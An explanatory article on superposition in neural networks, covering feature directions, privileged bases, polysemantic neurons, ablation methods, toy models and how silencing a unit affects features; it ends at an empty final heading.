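# Superposition in neural networks: why features need not match single units, and what silencing a unit does to them

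## Units, features and directions

Superposition in an artificial neural network means that a layer represents more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to earlier studies of word embeddings and classes it as one type of distributed representation, the long-standing proposal in neuroscience and machine learning that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many cells.

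According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks routinely represent more properties than a layer has units. A unit, or neuron, is one of the layer's numbers. Each property has a direction spread over many units, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular. If so, silencing one unit weakens many properties by different amounts and may remove none of them. Researchers dispute both the hypothesis and this consequence for trained networks. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons in current models have one main function. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai replied that the number of neurons a model needs for each word grows with the model's size.

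### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. Each entry is the activation of one unit, and the number of entries is the layer's dimension. A typical layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies an activation function to each entry of the result separately. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

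Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token separately.

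The MLP layers contain what people usually mean by a language model's neurons. Such a layer reads the stream x, multiplies it by an input matrix and applies the activation function, which gives one activation aⱼ for each neuron j. The layer then adds the following to the stream:

a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + a₃o₃ + …

Neuron j adds its activation aⱼ times a fixed vector oⱼ to the layer's sum (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The input determines only how much of that vector is added. Silencing neuron j changes aⱼ and leaves the other neurons' terms in that sum unchanged.

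Many current models instead use neurons that take two readings of the stream, pass one through the activation function and multiply the result by the other. Unlike a ReLU output, the product can be strongly negative, which matters for the geometry below.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

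### Features and the assumption that they add up

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as a passage being in French or part of a picture showing a curve bending left. No existing definition settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards the last, which defines a feature as roughly any property that a large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition is awkward in an argument about whether features correspond to neurons, because it assumes that they would in a large enough network.

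A small classifier, known as a probe, can be trained on a layer's activations to detect French very well, even if no later layer uses that information. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to alter the feature inside the network and measure the effect on the output, which they can try to do by silencing units.

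Most of the theory then assumes that features combine by addition. Let fᵢ be the value of feature i on a given input, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. Let wᵢ be its feature direction, a fixed vector with one entry for each unit. The assumption is that the activation vector h is

h = Σ fᵢwᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear, so a feature such as "this text is French" can be as complicated a function of the text as you like. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, and where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Networks also consist largely of matrix multiplications, which makes directions a natural way for them to represent information. The hypothesis is still an assumption. Networks can be built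 to store information in other ways, and Shi and colleagues write the formula for a trained network as an approximation. Where the formula fails badly, a feature's direction is not meaningful, and neither is any calculation of how much of that direction lies on a given unit.

When the formula holds, we can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product is exactly fᵢ. If some of them overlap, it also contains a fraction of every overlapping feature that is present, a false signal called interference.

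### Why some axes are special

Infinitely many coordinate systems can describe the same vector. The units are just the coordinates the computer stores, and whether they deserve more attention than any other set of axes depends on what the network does with them.

There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a word embedding to mean anything that a random direction doesn't. If you multiply every word's vector by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that come next by the inverse of M, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate has changed. People who study embeddings therefore look for meaningful directions instead, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

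An activation function removes this freedom to rotate the axes, because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the choice of axes affects the result, researchers say that a ReLU layer has a privileged basis. The MLP activations in a transformer have one, but in theory the residual stream does not, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix that could absorb any rotation.

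A feature whose direction lies along a single unit is basis-aligned. A privileged basis gives training some reason to produce such features. They can be common even though a privileged basis does not guarantee them. Without a privileged basis, it makes little sense to ask whether a particular neuron is interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the point, which they credit to Smolensky in 1986, that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. They report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

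The theory also slightly oversimplifies the residual stream, whose axes are somewhat special in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should leave only about a thirty-sixth of its magnitude on each coordinate. Instead, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained models with a random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The extreme values in the stream disappeared and the models performed just as well, so the special axes are a side effect that the model doesn't need. They tentatively attribute this effect to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each stored weight separately.

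### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron can seem polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Hacking and scripture seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the same word for both.

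*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, warns that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply superposition, although people often read them as a sign of it. The statement that features don't match units can mean that the feature directions point away from the unit axes, or that there are more features than dimensions. Of these, only the second forces some of the directions to overlap.

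Two features and two units are enough to see this, in an example that Shi and colleagues use. Let f₁ measure how French a text is and f₂ how much it concerns dogs. In the aligned arrangement the first direction is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), so each unit carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

The first unit now has activation 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Both units respond to French and to dogs, so anyone inspecting them one by one would call both polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the activations are about (1.41, 2.83), and their dot products with w₁ and w₂ recover 3 and 1. The features don't interfere with each other, and no information is lost. There is no superposition, because there are only two features in two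 dimensions, but silencing either unit would still damage both features.

Rotating features like this might be useful to a network. For instance, it can multiply two inputs x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The natural units for this respond to x + y and x − y, which are the same 45-degree mixtures.

The example needs a unit whose activation can be negative. When a text concerns dogs and isn't French, the first unit's activation is below zero, which is impossible for a plain ReLU output. Orthogonal directions with only non-negative entries cannot share a unit, because no term in their dot product is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Features that share a ReLU unit must therefore have directions less than 90° apart, such as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With these directions, both units are again polysemantic. Reading along a feature's direction now picks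 up interference from the other feature, but the readout (4h₁ − 2h₂)/3 still recovers f₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues adopt a formal definition of superposition that requires overlapping directions and recoverable values, so it can cover even this pair, although the pair doesn't meet the more common definition of having more features than dimensions.

Rotating the axes cannot separate three features in two units, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The most even arrangement sets the three directions 120 degrees apart, and reading the first feature along its own direction then gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. No other linear readout can fix this, since none can recover three independent unknowns from two numbers. If all three features occur at equal strength, the activations cancel to zero, and the input is indistinguishable from one with no features. The arrangement works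 well only when features rarely occur together, which is the case when they are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Small networks learn arrangements of this kind when features are sparse enough.

Three directions in a plane can't all be nearly perpendicular to one another, but high-dimensional spaces have much more room. Shi and colleagues quote a bound from Welch (1974) on how small the largest overlap among a set of unit-length directions can be. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is just 0.03. It doesn't guarantee that a network can reach this figure, but it does show that ten features per dimension need not mean heavy interference between any two of them.

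### Ways of silencing a unit

Experimenters can suppress a unit in several ways, which don't all test the same thing. Below, aⱼ is the unit's ordinary activation on the given input.

| Operation | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What does the network do with this unit switched off? |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a set of inputs | What does it do when the unit tells it nothing about this particular input? |
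| Resample ablation | The unit's value on another input, drawn at random | What does it do when the unit has a realistic value that is unrelated to this input? |
| Scaling | c × aⱼ, for some constant c | How does the effect change as the unit gets weaker? |
| Thresholding | 0 if aⱼ is smaller in size than a cutoff, otherwise aⱼ | Does the network need its weak activations? |
| Random dropout | 0 with probability p, otherwise aⱼ (often scaled up to compensate) | How well does the network cope when any unit may go missing? |

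Zeroing, averaging and resampling are all forms of ablation, and experimenters can apply them to a direction as easily as to a unit. Dropout, which is mainly a training method, silences units at random. Thresholding selects units by the strength of their activations, so it silences different units on different inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a version of thresholding that removes whichever neuron activations are weakest each time the model runs.

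The rest of the network receives zero as a value like any other, not as an "off" signal. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be highly unusual for some components, so setting them to zero sends the later layers a strong and peculiar signal. If a unit stays around 5 on every input, setting it to zero is a large change, while setting it to its mean hardly disturbs anything. If a unit is instead zero on 99 inputs out of 100 and 10 on the other one, its mean is 0.1 and a resampled value is nearly always 0, so zero, mean and resample ablation have almost the same effect.

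Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two harms from silencing a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows how much the component mattered. To isolate it as far as possible, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage.

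They tried this on GPT-2-small, a small, early language model, using sentences where it has to choose the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing its output with their best constant did 11.1 percent of the damage that zeroing did, 33.0 percent of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that from resampling. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the replacement value. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the percentages may not carry over to single neurons, but harm from the replacement value can be mistaken for harm from losing the component at any scale.

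Replacing a unit's output with its mean does not always do less damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while silencing progressively more of the network. Zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean. A likely explanation is that ReLU units often output exactly zero, so later layers often receive that value, whereas a unit may rarely output its mean. For a similar reason, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes setting a neuron to its most frequent value. Which replacement is neutral depends on the unit, so a large drop in performance after zeroing a unit is, by itself, weak evidence that the unit carried much information.

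## Why a small trained network makes features share units

To check whether training ever produces superposition, you need a network whose features you know in advance. Elhage and colleagues got one by inventing the features. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number counts as a feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

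h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction wᵢ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction, which is the simple readout described above. The network then adds a learned constant, the bias bᵢ, to each reading and applies ReLU. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters choose for each feature:

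L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

### From two features to five in a plane

A small network with two dimensions can be trained to represent five features of unequal importance. If the features are present on every input, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. As the features become sparser, meaning present on fewer inputs, they start to form pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, so two dimensions can hold four features. When they are sparser still, the network represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. If the five features are equally important and each is present on 5 percent of inputs, the pentagon is regular and neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart.

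Larger versions behave in much the same way. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features begin to share dimensions before the most important ones do.

### Why sparsity pays for the overlap

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second. Its squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is present, so its expected loss is p.

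Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the loss is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is 2p². Sharing reduces the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.02 at p = 0.1, and from 0.01 to 0.0002 at p = 0.01.

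The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the second feature alone produces a reading of −1 for the first, so interference occurs whenever a feature appears, however rare the features are. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance at any value of p, so the total error is the same as if the network had stored one feature perfectly and always guessed the average for the other. Elhage and colleagues use earlier results to make the general point that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

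For more than two features, they split the loss according to how many features are present. If features are sparse enough, nearly every input contains none or one. An empty input causes errors only if some bias is positive. When feature i is the only one present, the reading for any other feature j should be zero, but before the ReLU it is

xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ) + bⱼ

If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the first term is negative and the ReLU removes it without adding error. If they are closer than that, the network can still cancel a small false signal with a negative bias.

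In the regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two readings of 0.31, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.69 and erase the feature whenever its value was below 0.31. The trained networks use a slight negative bias and adjust the lengths of the directions to compensate.

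Readings can be very inaccurate when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their readings fall to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, has a reading of 0.62. But when each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, only about 2 percent of inputs contain two or more of the five. That share would rise to 81 percent if each feature were present on half of inputs.

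### Sudden changes between arrangements

Elhage and colleagues mapped the transitions by training networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. The second feature was either ignored, given the dimension to itself, or made to share it with the first. The borders between these outcomes were sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reported that a version without biases can also represent two dense, important features in the same direction, so that it can't distinguish them.

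The pentagon changes just as suddenly. As one of its five features gradually becomes rarer, the other four first move closer to it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapses into two pairs of opposite features, and the network stops representing the rare one.

To measure how much room each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each feature in a pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered around fractions like these, so even larger networks tended to split their space into small, separate shapes.

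These shapes may be specific to this model, as Elhage and colleagues suspect. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same measure, called capacity, in a model with a quadratic activation function. In that model, too, important features get whole dimensions and unimportant ones get nothing. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds that of a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally large. But in some cases where the ReLU model forms small polygons, the quadratic model puts many features into a single large block.

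Features that tend to occur together also get perpendicular directions if there is room, while features that never occur together often end up pointing in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless.

### Which neurons end up with several features

The results so far don't concern neurons, because the hidden layer h has no activation function and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with h = ReLU(Wx), using ten features and five neurons. In this version, many features lined up with single neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, neurons began to represent several features, and at some sparsity levels the same network contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons.

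This version has an awkward flaw: the task doesn't require the hidden ReLU, so the network avoids it if it can. Given a bias on the hidden layer, for example, it shifts every neuron into the positive range, where ReLU does nothing. They therefore gave the next network a task that needs the ReLU. Inputs range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each one. The obvious solution is

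|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which takes two neurons per feature. The network had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at that rate.

With dense inputs, each neuron again served one feature, but with sparse inputs the network handled more features than it had neurons by having features share neurons. At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the most important features tended to keep serving one feature each, while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for several others. If you looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly, you would conclude that it had one function, even though its weaker activations would come from many features.

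In these networks, a neuron is more likely to represent several features if the features are rare and of little importance. The starting point of training also matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares two ways of getting neurons with a single function, called monosemantic neurons. One is to penalize the total size of the activations, but too weak a penalty produces polysemantic neurons and too strong a penalty hurts performance. The other is to start training with negative biases, which gave neurons about as monosemantic as the best penalty did, with a lower loss.

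### Polysemantic neurons by accident

If the starting point matters, some neurons might become polysemantic even though the network has room to keep every feature separate. Lecomte and colleagues argued this in a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity*, and the preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in detail.

The network resembles the first toy model, but it has no biases and at least as many neurons as features, and training penalizes large hidden activations. Each input contains exactly one feature. At the start, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature is connected to only one neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest initial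 weight.

Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If their weights there have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one loses the neuron. Half the time the signs are opposite, so the output ReLU removes this interference and training doesn't separate them. There are about n²/2 pairs of n features, so training should leave about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. This formula agreed well with experiments on 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, for which it gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest.

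When features share neurons because there are too few neurons, adding neurons until there are as many as features would solve the problem. Two features can also land on the same neuron by accident, and preventing that would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features. Ablation also has a different effect when the sharing is accidental, because each feature lies wholly on one neuron. Silencing a neuron that two features share removes both completely and leaves the others untouched.

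A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted far fewer polysemantic neurons if they did. The objection is fair because two features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel whenever both are present, which creates pressure during training to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues replied that the assumption is fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide, but agreed that someone should test it. They present accidental sharing as an additional cause of polysemantic neurons, compatible with superposition, and leave open which cause is more common in real networks.

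### How many features fit

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension m. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of size around 1/√m. The chance that the dot product exceeds a limit ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2), so at least exp(mε²/4) directions can fit with every pair within that limit. If ε is 0.2, a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for at least 22,000 directions, and one with 2,000 dimensions has room for over 400 million.

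Small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. With k features present, a false reading can be as large as k times the largest overlap, so the overlaps have to shrink in proportion to 1/k. Because they shrink only in proportion to 1/√width, the width has to grow with k². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that no linear readout can do much better. Reading any combination of up to k out of n features within a fixed error requires a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), and a width of order k² log n is enough.

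Sparse optimization needs much less width than a linear readout. It searches for the combination of feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough when k of n features are active. Ten times as many simultaneous features therefore require roughly ten times the width, compared with roughly a hundred times for a linear readout. But the search is a separate computation, whereas the next layer of a network applies a single matrix to its input. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading doesn't help much.

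This bound is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU was essential, because the bound covers the worst possible combination of features, while the toy model's loss is an average. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when the toy model's own readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), correctly identifies which features are present. For suitable directions, it works for every combination of up to about √m features. If the features are present at random, it works with high probability for up to about m/log n features, because the false signals have mixed signs and largely cancel. With m = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 features in the worst case and 700 in the typical case.

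Garg and colleagues also point out that two features can have quite similar directions and still be easy to tell apart, which matters for interpreting directions in a trained network. For a clean readout, the vector that reads one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others, but the feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Computing with shared neurons

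These bounds all concern storing features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes storage from computational superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. In the residual stream, the problem is mainly storage. In an MLP layer, each neuron applies its activation function to a mixture of features, so the interference between features is no longer just a dot product.

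In the absolute-value network, Elhage and colleagues traced a neuron shared by two features, A and B. Its input weights are 2 from A and −½ from B, and its output weights are ½ to A and 2 to B. When B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron's activation is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to B's output and a small error of ¼ to A's. When A is 1 and B is 0, the activation is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to A's output but an erroneous 4 to B's. A second neuron lowers B's output enough that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

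*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs to compute many ANDs at once, where the AND of two features is present only if both are. The bound comes from counting. A list of N outputs can come in N! orders, so a design that can produce any of these lists needs about N log N bits of parameters to specify which one. A layer of m neurons connected to another m has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order √(N log N).

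At most, m neurons can compute on the order of m²/log m features, although m dimensions can store exponentially many. Ignoring constants, computing a million features would take almost 4,000 neurons, while storing them would take a few dozen dimensions at most. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit on computation, using about √N log N neurons for N features.

Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list in the family. A network built for one task can be smaller. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the ANDs of all pairs of input features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of them are present. To read the AND of two features, you average the activations of all the neurons that receive both. Each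 output therefore depends on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many outputs. The required width grows only as the eighth power of log d, where d is the number of input features. But for a million features, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion, so we can learn little from the result about networks of practical size.

In the same work, even a suitable layer of random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, so a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

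### The compressed-computation dispute

A construction only proves that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. Training seemed to find them in a 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues, who trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Without sharing neurons between features, the best solution would presumably be to get 50 outputs exactly right and ignore the rest, for an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

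Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's inputs passed through a fixed random embedding, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the embedding's directions weren't exactly perpendicular, a little of every input leaked into every other output, and the neurons had to correct for it. Mathematically, this is the same as training the 50 neurons alone on the target

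y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. Part of the target was therefore a linear function that the neurons could partly fit without computing any extra ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the trained network works, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, the loss of the advantage at M = 0 is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

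Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a different result by training the network on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim had worked on both earlier studies. The two researchers also removed the residual connection, which removes the mixing. Under squared error, one error of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as 25 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, the single large error adds 25 times as much as the 25 small ones combined, so ignoring half the features greatly increases the loss.

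With squared error, the network still learned half the features and dropped the others. With the error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about a twenty-eighth of what it would have been had it learned only half. Each feature activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was the strongest. Sharing neurons makes the network less accurate. Its outputs are only about 81 percent of the correct size, which keeps the false signals small.

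This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but doesn't always do so when features outnumber neurons. The absolute-value network shared neurons under plain squared error, while the compressed-computation network did not. One likely reason is that the absolute-value network has a ReLU and a bias on its output, which can remove false signals, and the compressed-computation network has neither.

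### What the toy models leave open about large networks

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, as well as the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons. They are much less confident that the polygons will. Some neurons in language models resemble those in the absolute-value network, with strong activations that look clean and weaker ones that look mixed. This is only weak support, because a neuron that was just noisy at low activations would look similar.

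Shi and colleagues report a more quantitative comparison by Liu and colleagues. In a toy model with heavy superposition, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m increases, because the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m. When Liu and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of openly available language models as a function of width, they found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The match suggests, but doesn't show, that interference causes the loss in those models.

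The toy networks' training also encouraged features to share units, because the experimenters supplied a long list of sparse features and penalized the network for each one it failed to reproduce. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so we can't simply count whether its features outnumber its neurons. A language model's training rewards only the prediction of the next token, so it doesn't reward features that don't improve that prediction.

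Elhage and colleagues argue that sharing neurons also helps because an ordinary network uses computation on every neuron, including inactive ones. Mixture-of-experts models run only some blocks of neurons on each input, so they should have less superposition.

The best-understood toy model has no activation function on its hidden layer, so its closest counterpart in a transformer is the residual stream. But researchers usually silence neurons in the MLP layers. The relevant toy evidence for those neurons comes from work on computation, which is less settled. In that work, whether features shared units depended on the task, the output layer and the loss.

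## What silencing one unit does to each feature

When features share units, we can calculate how zeroing one of those units affects each feature. We assume that every feature direction has length 1 and that later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction.

### A unit's share of a feature

Let wᵢₖ be the entry of feature i's direction for unit k. The activation of unit k is then hₖ = Σ fᵢwᵢₖ, and the reading of feature j in the undamaged layer is

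rⱼ = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The dot product has one term for each unit, and zeroing unit k deletes the term wⱼₖhₖ. Writing out hₖ as a sum over features gives the new reading:

rⱼ′ = fⱼ(1 − wⱼₖ²) + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ − wᵢₖwⱼₖ)

Silencing unit k removes the fraction wⱼₖ² of feature j's own signal, which is unit k's share of the feature. It also changes the interference from each other feature i by −fᵢwᵢₖwⱼₖ, which can be positive or negative.

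A feature's shares add up to 1 because they are the squared entries of a vector of length 1. If you silence each unit in turn, restoring it before silencing the next, the feature's losses therefore total 100 percent, whether they come from one unit or from a thousand. If n features occupy m units, the shares on each unit add up to n/m on average. Silencing an average unit removes one feature's worth of signal when there are as many features as units, and ten features' worth when there are ten times as many, even if no single feature loses much.

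Superposition increases this total, but silencing a unit can partly damage features without it. In the earlier example, where French and dogs had perpendicular directions and values of 3 and 1, zeroing the first unit turns both readings into 2. Each reading is half of the feature's own value plus half of the other's, so a very French text that mentions dogs in passing has equal readings for both.

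Replacing the activation with its mean, or with any other constant c, leaves the shares unchanged. It adds cwⱼₖ to feature j's reading on every input, and the feature's effect on its own reading still shrinks by wⱼₖ². Since the replacement value only shifts the readings in this linear setting, the harm that Li and Janson call spoofing has to come from how later layers respond to the shift.

### The pentagon with one unit silenced

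The regular pentagon from the toy network is a case with superposition. If we turn it so that feature 1 lies exactly along unit 1, each feature's loss is the squared cosine of its angle from unit 1 when unit 1 is silenced, and the squared sine of that angle when unit 2 is silenced.

| Feature | Angle to unit 1's axis | Loss from silencing unit 1 | Loss from silencing unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 0% |
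| 2 | 72° | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 144° | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 216° | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 288° | 9.5% | 90.5% |

Each column adds up to 250 percent, because five features share two units.

Silencing unit 1 also changes the interference between features. Features 2 and 3 have entries of opposite sign on unit 1, 0.31 and −0.81, and the product of those entries was canceling part of their overlap on unit 2. With unit 1 silent, their overlap rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Suppose only feature 3 is present, at strength 1. Before the silencing, the reading for feature 3 is 1 and the reading for feature 2 is 0.31. Afterwards, they are 0.35 and 0.56, so the highest reading belongs to an absent feature. Silencing the unit also removes some false signals. The overlap between features 3 and 4 falls from 0.31 to −0.35, and a ReLU on the output would turn that negative reading into zero.

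Feature 1 disappears completely because of the orientation chosen for the example. The toy network's hidden layer has no privileged basis, so training can leave the pentagon at any angle. If the pentagon is turned by 9 degrees, the five features lose 98, 2, 79, 50 and 21 percent when unit 1 is silenced. The total loss is the same, but no feature disappears completely.

The example also relies on units that can have negative activations. If all the directions have only non-negative entries, as they must for plain ReLU units, the product wᵢₖwⱼₖ is never negative and silencing a unit cannot increase an overlap. Silencing can still add interference, though, because later layers don't have to read a feature along its own direction. For the ReLU pair (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the exact readout of the first feature was (4h₁ − 2h₂)/3. Zeroing the second unit changes this readout from f₁ to 1.33f₁ +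 0.67f₂, so it overstates the first feature by a third and adds a false signal from the second.

In general, a unit's share of the feature is the product of two entries, one from the feature direction and one from the vector that reads it. If the readout is correctly scaled, the shares still sum to 1, but they can be negative or larger than 1. In this example, they are 4/3 and −1/3. Silencing a unit can therefore raise the reading even when the code is perfectly linear.

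### One unit among a thousand

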